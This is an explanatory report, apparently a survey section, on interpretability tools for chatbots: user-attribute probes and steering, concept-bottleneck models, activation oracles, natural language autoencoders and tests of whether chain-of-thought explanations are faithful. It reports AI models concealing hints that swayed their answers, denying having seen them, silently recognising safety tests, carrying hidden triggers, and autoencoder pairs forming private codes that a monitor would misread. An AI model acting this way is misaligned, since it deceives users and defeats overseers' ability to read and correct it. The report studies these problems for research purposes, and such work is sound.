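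A method can succeed at reading a model's internal state but fail to steer it reliably. Choi and colleagues trained decoders, networks that answer questions about another model's activations. A decoder that read a single middle layer could often tell what the model had inferred, but reliable steering required a decoder that read all the layers at once.

Control is the stronger test, but it shows only that the model's answers can depend on a direction. To find out whether an answer in an ordinary conversation did depend on it, a developer could remove the direction instead of adding to it. If *v* has length 1, the software replaces *a* with *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v* and runs the model again. An unchanged answer would suggest that the inference didn't affect that answer, unless the model also stores the inference elsewhere. Choi and colleagues accept that passing both of their tests doesn't prove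 they have found the model's "true" representation, and they doubt that one always exists.

Their work also shows how much harder real conversations are to decode than synthetic ones. On a collection of real chats, the decoder for a Llama model with 8 billion weights matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. These figures come from a different model and method, so they don't refute TalkTuner's. But a label such as "gender: female" can correctly report what the model inferred even when the user isn't female, so a display should make clear whether it claims to show the user's gender or the model's belief about it.

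### Attributes and stereotypes

TalkTuner's probes may have learned stereotypes rather than user attributes from the synthetic conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) points out that a language model asked to write a conversation for a female user expresses her gender mostly through stereotypical content. A probe trained on such conversations could learn to detect an interest in clothing design instead of her gender.

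They built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate the two. Some simulated users stated an attribute and then discussed neutral subjects. Others discussed subjects that people associate with a different group, as when a man asks about clothing design. All three open models they tested sometimes made assumptions that contradicted the user's stated gender. Steering with the probe's weights moved the models back towards the stated identity.

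The same experiments show that a probe's reading can lose accuracy faster than the model loses the information. After six rounds of neutral conversation, the probe on the OLMo model identified the user's stated age group only 67% of the time. The model itself still rated the correct age group as the most likely ending to the unfinished sentence about 90% of the time. A user watching the probe's display would think the chatbot had forgotten her age.

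Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used training examples that also mentioned other people, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe had to learn to distinguish the user's income from the neighbour's. They found directions for gender, race and class in four newer open models, and steering again changed the output. For example, pushing along the race direction shifted the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from between Nigeria and France.

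These inferences also affect advice. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5 had to recommend either a stereotypically male occupation or a stereotypically female one. It chose the male one in 82.7% of cases when its stored notes on the user mentioned sports associated with men, and in 62.5% when they mentioned sports associated with women. But when users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context. Someone who checks for bias by stating her gender could therefore conclude that gender has no effect on the advice.

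The evidence on GPT-5 is purely behavioural, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's weights. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti infer from the open models that GPT-5 also encodes gender internally. This is likely correct, but only OpenAI could check it or build a TalkTuner for GPT-5.

### What people did with the displays

Only 19 people took part in TalkTuner's user study, and most had a background in science or technology. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that the tool improved self-reported transparency and user experience. A study this small can show that people are able to use such controls and like them, but not how people without technical training would interpret the readings or whether they would get better answers.

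Two later studies recruited many more people online, but their displays had no controls and showed the chatbot's traits instead of the user's. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, about half saw a circular chart of its traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

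As in ConEx, the researchers subtracted average activations to get a vector for each trait, but they used responses that showed the trait and responses that showed its opposite. The chart displayed how far the activation at the end of the user's instructions pointed along each vector. People rated the chart's helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7, and most wanted to use one again. However, they didn't revise their instructions more often, end up with different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour.

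Users who saw the chart did report more trust in their chatbot afterwards, 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1 in the group without it. The increase in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not have caused the gap. If it did, that would be worrying, because some of the readings were poor. When the researchers asked for set levels of hallucination, or making things up, the score for it explained only about a third of the variation.

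The 2026 study had 246 participants and a display that changed during the conversation. It covered six traits. The software computed each score from the activation at the end of the user's latest message, before the chatbot had written any of its reply:

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

Participants chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot on all six traits. One group saw no scores, another saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and a third saw the chart update after every message, with a history of each trait. Karny and colleagues found that the gap between people's ratings and the average scores was modestly smaller (by 0.36 standard deviations) for people who saw a chart. It was also smaller with the updating chart than with the fixed one. Only people who saw no chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

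However, the researchers judged the ratings against the same kind of scores the display showed. As they point out, participants had to combine readings from the whole conversation and could not just copy one, but a person who remembers that the empathy dot was mostly on the left can still do well without knowing anything more about the chatbot. Although the study shows that people can take in the display, whether they understood the chatbot better depends on whether the scores were accurate.

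One participant's conversation gives reason to doubt this. The participant asked for advice on making friends, found the replies "very kind and empathetic", and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, but its empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by the participant, who had ignored the display, but the score could also be wrong. In another conversation, the chatbot's empathy score dropped to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings, and that participant did find the chatbot uncaring.

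The scores had passed a validation test, closely matching the level of each trait that written instructions asked for. Three people checked the instructions, but not the replies. Having independent readers rate the replies in the real conversations would help to decide who is right when a participant disagrees with a score. It would not settle every case, because examining the chatbot's internal state is meant to catch tendencies that the text doesn't reveal.

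A warning attached to the text is easier for users to check. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a prototype that flags possibly manipulative chatbot replies. It highlights the wording, names the tactic and explains in one sentence how the tactic works, so users can read the passage and disagree with the warning. It also names a possible hidden incentive behind the tactic, but users can't verify that from the text alone.

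### Side effects of steering

Steering a chatbot towards one property usually changes others too, because the directions that represent them overlap. Suppose the direction for low income is (1, 0) and the direction for little education is (0.6, 0.8). Adding the low-income vector with a strength of 3 also raises the reading for little education by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A user who steered towards low income to get cheaper flight suggestions could therefore also get simpler explanations.

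A developer can subtract the overlap, which leaves the vector (0.64, −0.48). Adding this vector still raises the income reading by 0.64 per unit of strength, but doesn't change the education reading. This works only for properties that someone has measured, and the model may use many others.

Features from a sparse autoencoder, like those in ConceptViz, offer many more possible controls. Strengthening a feature means adding more of the direction the autoencoder uses for that feature when it rebuilds activations. But the automatic labels can be too broad to describe a control accurately. If a feature labelled "heroes" mainly represents film characters, strengthening it won't make the chatbot write about firefighters.

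Every kind of vector is hard to set to the right strength. A vector applied too weakly may change nothing, and one applied too strongly can produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Karny and colleagues cite earlier work in which extreme steering reduced a model's capabilities, and mention this as a drawback of giving users direct control over traits. TalkTuner's rates of 93% to 100% measure whether the pinned value took effect. A developer would also need to test the model on unrelated questions, such as arithmetic or geography, at every setting of the control, and limit the control to the range where the answers stay correct.

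### Language models with a built-in concept layer

Developers can also give a language model a concept layer of its own. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, convert existing language models into ones they call CB-LLMs. For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, they proceed as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label, such as "good food" for positive reviews.
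2. A separate model scores how similar each review is to each concept.
3. The software corrects these scores, as described below.
4. The language model learns to reproduce the corrected scores in a new layer with one neuron per concept.
5. A final layer learns to choose the label from a weighted sum of the concept neurons, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at or near zero.

The user can see how many points each concept contributed and change a concept's value, as in an image bottleneck. The loss in accuracy is very small. On film reviews, the CB-LLM was right 94.1% of the time, against 94.6% for an ordinary network. On a much larger set of Yelp reviews, it did slightly better than the ordinary network, with 98.1% against 97.8%.

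Much of this accuracy comes from the correction in step 3, which deserves more scrutiny than the paper gives it. The software sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept is listed under a different label from the review's. For example, a one-star review might praise the food but complain about a rude waiter. "Good food" is on the list for positive reviews, so its target becomes zero even though the review praises the food. Training on such targets causes leakage, in which the neuron learns partly to detect good food and partly to detect positive reviews.

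Without the correction, accuracy on film reviews was 90.1%. The extra four points may come partly from fixing real scoring errors, but "good food: absent" is a false statement about that review. A user who corrects it pushes the model towards the wrong label.

Sun and colleagues report that people rated CB-LLMs about 1.5 times as high as earlier systems in what they call a faithfulness evaluation. Participants judged whether a neuron's name suited the texts that activated it most, and which of two models gave better explanations. The first task checks names only against the strongest examples, so a name can pass and still be wrong about a mixed review. The second measures what this report calls plausibility.

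Text generation is harder than classification because the model has to predict each word rather than a single label. In the text-generation version, setting a concept neuron to a high value steers the text towards that concept. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets users control its response. They report that their model generates text as well as standard models do, which would be an advantage over steering from outside. But users can set only the concepts that developers trained into the layer, whereas developers can add a new probe to an ordinary chatbot without retraining it.

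### Privacy and the choice of dials

A probe lets a company record what a chatbot infers about a user. TalkTuner shows users the chatbot's estimate of their income, but the same software could just as easily store that estimate for advertisers. With one of the models that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested, a probe needed only first names to tell a typical woman's name from a typical man's in about 99% of pairs. They also cite a finding that ChatGPT's memory held the first names of 15% of its users in June 2024.

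*Language Models Model Us* argues that people might not want chatbots to infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs routinely, even if nobody misuses the result. It adds that a system with detailed information about a user is better able to deceive them. Showing users the inference doesn't prevent it, and letting them fix the value only replaces one assumption with another. An "unknown" setting that removed the direction representing the attribute would protect privacy better. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest blocking personalisation based on attributes the user didn't intend to disclose. As a rule of thumb, they consider personalisation probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

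Whoever builds the panel also decides which categories exist. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used probes for two genders, two races and two classes, and they acknowledge that such categories fail to capture people's identities. A user who belongs to none of these categories would still get a reading. Choosing colours also involves judgement. Karny and colleagues put "romantic" in the red section of their chart with the potentially harmful traits because of their concern about emotional dependence, but many users of companion apps would disagree.

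*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a dashboard could warn users when safety-relevant features become active. A company would have to be willing to show such warnings about its own product, and it might rather let users adjust formality than sycophancy. Independent auditors with access to the model's activations could check what the dashboard leaves out.

Some faults should not be left for users to correct through a panel. The traveller can set her income to "high" and find out about the direct flights, but the information given to people who never open the panel would still depend on what the chatbot assumes about them. The developer should correct the model so that it gives everyone the same information about flights.

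## Translating internal activations into sentences

TalkTuner can show only the attributes its developers chose, and a sparse autoencoder gives a list of separately labelled features. If a traveller asks about flights to Hawaii, the list might include "low prices", "islands" and "aeroplanes", and she would have to work out how they fit together. A sentence such as "The user wants cheap flights to Hawaii and probably has a low income" connects them for her, and it can include things that no developer thought to measure.

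The AI company Anthropic has trained language models to describe the internal activations of its chatbot, Claude, in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the work, points out that trained researchers have to interpret the output of earlier tools, while people can read text directly.

Sentences also bring a new risk, because they can easily add reasons that a reading such as "low income: 0.93" doesn't give. A sentence might say that the chatbot left out the direct flights because of the user's income, and readers can't tell from the wording whether the activation supports that reason. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so a description can be highly plausible without being faithful to the activation.

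### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Choi and colleagues' decoders do this too, but only for questions about the user. Karvonen and colleagues want an activation oracle to handle any question. It works as follows:

1. Software runs the target model on a text and records the activations of one layer.
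2. The oracle receives a prompt with a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. In an early layer of the oracle, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle answers in words.

The addition in step 3 follows the formula

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *h* is the oracle's activation, *v* is the recorded one, and ‖ ‖ stands for length. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 10), the software shrinks it to (0, 5) before adding it, which gives (3, 9). A recorded activation of (0, 0.1) would give the same result, so the oracle receives every activation at a comparable strength.

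The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, and in the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicted the words before or after the recorded activations. Developers can produce any number of examples of the third kind without labelling anything, because the text itself contains the answer.

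Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information the target model had learned but that was not in the text. In one test, the target model had learned to help people guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, the target model had learned facts about fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and the text contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. These scores are low, but they suggest that an oracle sometimes does more than summarise the text.

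A lay user would struggle to tell the oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrong and that nobody trained it to express uncertainty. In the secret-word test, it gave a wrong answer about four times out of five.

The question put to an oracle can also influence its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question could shift test scores by 10%. If someone asks whether a chatbot has assumed she speaks Russian, the oracle may give a plausible answer based on the question alone.

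### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a specific question. It consists of two language models, which start as copies of the target model. The activation verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor predicts *h* from *z* alone.

This round trip solves a practical problem. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so people can't write model answers for the verbaliser to learn from. But software can easily measure how close the reconstructed activation is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two models in four steps:

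1. They ran the target model on a large collection of texts, recorded activations from one layer, and scaled each to length 1. For the Claude models they evaluated, the layer was about two thirds of the way through.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote short summaries of some of the texts, listing what a language model would need to keep track of. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Without this preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense.
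3. The verbaliser described new activations, and the reconstructor turned the descriptions back into activations.
4. The reconstructor's weights changed to reduce its error. The verbaliser became more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to small errors, while a penalty kept its style close to that of the summaries.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times, and the target model stays the same throughout. Both models are trying to minimise the squared error

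*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. To report the result, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average. Suppose there are four activations, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each has a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstruction of (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.5), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. If the other three squared errors are also 0.29, the FVE is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

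The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula compares only activations, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions for information they expected the activations to hold. The results improved during training, but sometimes only slightly. In one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

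### Changing a poem by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had prepared the rhyme before writing the line.

To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and software subtracted the first from the second to get a difference Δ. It then steered the model by adding this difference at the line break:

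*h′* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

If the two reconstructions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6), then Δ is (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. With α = 0.5, the software would change an activation of (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.4). Any error shared by both reconstructions cancels out in Δ.

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some poems came out garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. Editing the sentence isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a control, though a user might well prefer it to moving a slider.

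This result is stronger evidence for the description than how plausible it sounds, because it shows that a direction derived from the description can change the poem. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might only have made the model more likely to write about mice.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions indicated a reward for even numbers, and the model almost always gave one even when the user asked for an odd number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. However, small details of the prompt changed the model's behaviour, and the experiment apparently couldn't be repeated through the public version of the model.

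Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, which the experiment can't rule out, the activation would affect the choice of number but might represent the task instructions rather than a belief.

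### Invented details

The description of the rabbit poem also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. False claims like these were usually related to the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they were about general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

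They advise people to read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and confirm important findings by other methods. For example, they investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even though nothing in the question clearly pointed to it. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and later found foreign-language questions there that had been translated into English while their answers had not. An ordinary user who received a Russian answer could read the same descriptions but couldn't search the training data.

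A user can check claims about the conversation by rereading it, but claims about what the model was doing internally are harder to check and may be wrong for the same reasons. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation represented only "Korean history", the verbaliser could mention a famous chronicle from its own knowledge. Nobody can trace a claim back to the part of the activation that produced it.

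A description can also leave out something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it, so a harmless description doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test checks for the wrong thing. They imagine a description that makes two claims about an activation: it responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only as far as the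 new words changed the reconstruction. The test would therefore not check whether the model was softening bad news.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy. Deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that a test that rewards closeness to the subject would be expected to give this result, since true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test any explanation of what the model was doing.

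Šekrst and Geld point out that checking the descriptions by other methods is hardest where it matters most. Anthropic uses the descriptions to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. It found such signs on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary chats. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed at the same level. These results are good evidence that the activations differ between tests and real use. They don't confirm the verbaliser's descriptions of the model as believing it is in a test, because an activation that represented only the artificial format of a test would produce the same pattern.

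### How little one false claim changes the score

The draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well the reconstruction test separates true descriptions from false ones. It used a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with the autoencoder's reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned both descriptions in each pair into activations, and the test selected the description whose activation was closer to the real one.

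| Competing description | How often the original description won |
|---|---|
| A description of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320 comparisons) |
| A near copy with one false claim | 60.2%, where guessing would give 50% |

The second result comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with guessing. In one pair, the only difference was that the false description said "copyright" instead of "trademark". On average, making one claim false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees. The test therefore penalised a true description more for being reworded than for being made false by a small edit.

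Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Since verbalisers often invent details, some pairs may have compared two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. The false claims were also all about the conversation, so someone reading the conversation could have caught them. The study doesn't show how the test handles claims about the model's internal processing.

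Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar weakness in a published autoencoder for the same model. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time to see whether the reconstruction depended on them, and detected a dependence for only about 2%, a lower bound because the method misses many real cases. Yet the descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the general subject. Many of the specific facts were largely missing from the activation, so the verbaliser couldn't have read them there.

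Denamganaï also reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which the summaries used to prepare the verbaliser contained implausible claims. The resulting autoencoder had an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal one, but a language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Although the judge may have been too strict, the experiment suggests that very different descriptions can achieve nearly the same FVE.

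The verbaliser and reconstructor may also develop a private code. For example, the verbaliser could write "red mirror" whenever a story mentions a blue mirror, and the reconstructor could learn to translate it back. The score would be high even though a person would read a false statement. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, it mostly ignored the coded words.

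Evidence from full-sized language models is more reassuring. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï likewise found that having an outside model reword descriptions usually did little damage. In today's descriptions, invented details are a much more immediate problem than codes.

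### Proposed repairs

Denamganaï suggests adding a training goal that requires true descriptions to score higher than similar false ones. This could work for claims about the conversation, because software can compare them with the text. For claims about the model's internal processing, developers would first need to know which ones are true.

Rewarding the verbaliser for better-supported claims can also fail. Dingeto tried to train it to make more claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up because the verbaliser restructured its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement.

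Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the target model instead. Developers choose facts in advance and, during training, add small predictors that push the model to keep those facts readable in its activations. On the artificial texts, new verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small language model, the verbalisers were correct only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with close to zero without RECAP.

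The more useful result may be that RECAP allows an independent check. Developers can use a probe to extract the chosen facts from the activation and compare them with the description. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions so that they contained false claims but still scored well. The probe scored 0.95 at separating true claims from false ones with RECAP and 0.51 without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As with FaCT, the drawback is that developers must change the network they want to explain. They can also check only the facts they chose beforehand, which gives up much of the freedom that makes sentences attractive.

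Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for presenting the descriptions:

- Researchers should test a sample of the claims by changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour.
- The display should separate the content that identifies the activation from claims about its purpose, and label untested purposes as hypotheses.
- It should report how often checkable claims are false, with stricter requirements when acting on a wrong claim would be costly.

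The second condition would be fairly easy to apply in a chatbot. For example, a traveller could see "Subject: cheap flights to Hawaii" in one box and "Untested: the chatbot is leaving out direct flights because it has inferred a low income" in another. The third needs more care, because the error rate for claims about the conversation may understate the error rate for claims about the model. Šekrst and Geld treat the rate for conversation claims as a minimum.

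### Readers outside the laboratory

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a Neuronpedia page where anyone can use the method to explain activations of two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Lin and Chanin warn that the explanations can be wrong and ask researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game.

In its announcement, Anthropic promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", but also mentions that the descriptions can include invented details and advises caution. Šekrst and Geld report that news outlets soon described the method as revealing what AI models really think. They worry that a regulator who believes this could treat a description as testimony, or take a lack of suspicious descriptions as proof that a model is innocent.

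So far, researchers have tested these tools on one another's models, often with language models as the users or judges. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated auditor found a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. None of the papers on activation oracles or natural language autoencoders discussed here reports a trial with lay readers.

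Lay readers may not follow the advice to look for themes, which requires comparing many descriptions of neighbouring words. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, so an app would probably show only a few. A trial could give people descriptions containing known false claims and count how many they later repeat as facts.

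## Explanations written by the model itself or by another model

Anyone who uses a chatbot can ask it why it gave an answer, whereas few people will ever see a verbaliser's description of an activation. Suppose the woman with the mole sends her photo to a general chatbot. It calls the mole harmless, and when she asks why, it writes that the border is smooth and the colour even. Its reply is a self-explanation, a model's own written account of why it gave an answer. She can't tell from the wording whether the border affected the chatbot's answer.

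### What the writer had to go on

A chatbot writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far. When the woman asks why, that text already contains the word "harmless". A natural continuation is a list of good reasons for calling a mole harmless, whether or not they influenced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. The claim that it has no access seems too strong, because most chatbots store activations from earlier tokens and reuse them for later ones, so some trace of how the model produced the answer could reach the explanation. But training mostly rewards coherent and helpful text, which a model can write without using that trace.

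Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model then computes its answer from a text that includes the reasoning, so a step such as "the border is smooth" can affect the result, but doesn't have to. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, so the user may get an explanation of an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

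A language model can also explain another network's output. The developer of the melanoma app might use one to write a paragraph under each score. If the language model receives only the photo and the label "melanoma", it can describe what melanomas usually look like, but it has no information about how this network chose the label. If it also receives attribution scores, it has some evidence of how the network did so.

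### Narrating another network's scores

The model that writes the explanation usually receives a short table instead of a heat map. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), the input includes the network type, the prediction and a ranked list of the features with the largest Shapley values. For a rejected loan applicant, the model might turn Shapley values of −1.2 for income and +0.4 for savings into "Your low income was the main reason, although your savings counted in your favour."

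Software can check such a sentence against the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a second language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative. The system compares these with the original scores and tells the model that wrote the narrative what to correct.

An explanation written by a language model can follow common assumptions instead of the attributions if it isn't checked. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) calls the most frequent kind of error a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In a German credit dataset, having no checking account and having a credit history recorded as "critical" both counted in the applicant's favour, but language models tended to present them as drawbacks. GPT-4o mini named the checking account as the most important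 factor whatever its rank in the table.

Language models also invented reasons when the table didn't seem to support a negative decision. In a third of the cases in a set of student records, the three largest scores all pointed towards passing. In those cases, two models from the company Mistral described favourable features as risks.

A rejected applicant who is wrongly told that her lack of a checking account counted against her might open one without improving her chances. She would have no reason to doubt the explanation, because she probably would have guessed the same thing. Even a narrative without such errors is only as faithful to the model as the attributions it describes.

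### Planting a hint

Because the correct reasons for a chatbot's answers are unknown, researchers can test its explanations by planting a reason and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

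Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023, according to Young, that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, where DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

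Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including some released around the beginning of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options, which left no text for the model to acknowledge. For the other five, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
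|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because people rarely paste a stolen answer key into a chat but often mention what somebody else thinks. If the woman writes that a friend who is a nurse thinks the mole is harmless, her message resembles the professor hint, which the models left out almost half the time.

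A model's reasoning can acknowledge most of the changes that hints cause and still leave many unacknowledged, if hints change its answers often. Hints changed about 22% of Seed-1.6-Flash's answers and 45% of those from Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% of these changes for Seed-1.6-Flash and 68% for Qwen3.5-27B. For both models, about 14% of all hinted questions therefore ended in a change that the reasoning didn't acknowledge.

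Users may see only the final answer, not the reasoning. A rougher keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the models were only asked to select an option, so a final answer could omit the hint simply because it gave no reasons. A fairer test would ask the models to explain their choice in the final answer.

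### What counts as an admission

The rates depend heavily on the judging method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 changed answers gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For the professor hint, the strictest method gave 53.9% and the most lenient 97.3%. The rates differ mainly because some methods accept a mention of the hint even if the model doesn't say that the hint affected its answer. For example, a model might write that the professor prefers option B, then present an unrelated argument for B.

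Young's hints were also blunter than Chen's, which may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's test and 39% on Chen's. Comparing figures from different hint tests therefore can't show whether models are becoming more honest.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option B first, then find and accept a bad argument for it. The written argument would then have contributed to the answer, but a reader still wouldn't know why the model examined option B first.

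Passing such a test isn't enough reason to trust a model, because one that reports a conspicuous hint may still fail to report subtler influences, such as a user's apparent income. Asking the model directly isn't reliable either, since *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had evidently affected their answers. The woman would learn more by starting a new conversation and sending the same photo without mentioning the nurse.

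### Changing the reason the model gave

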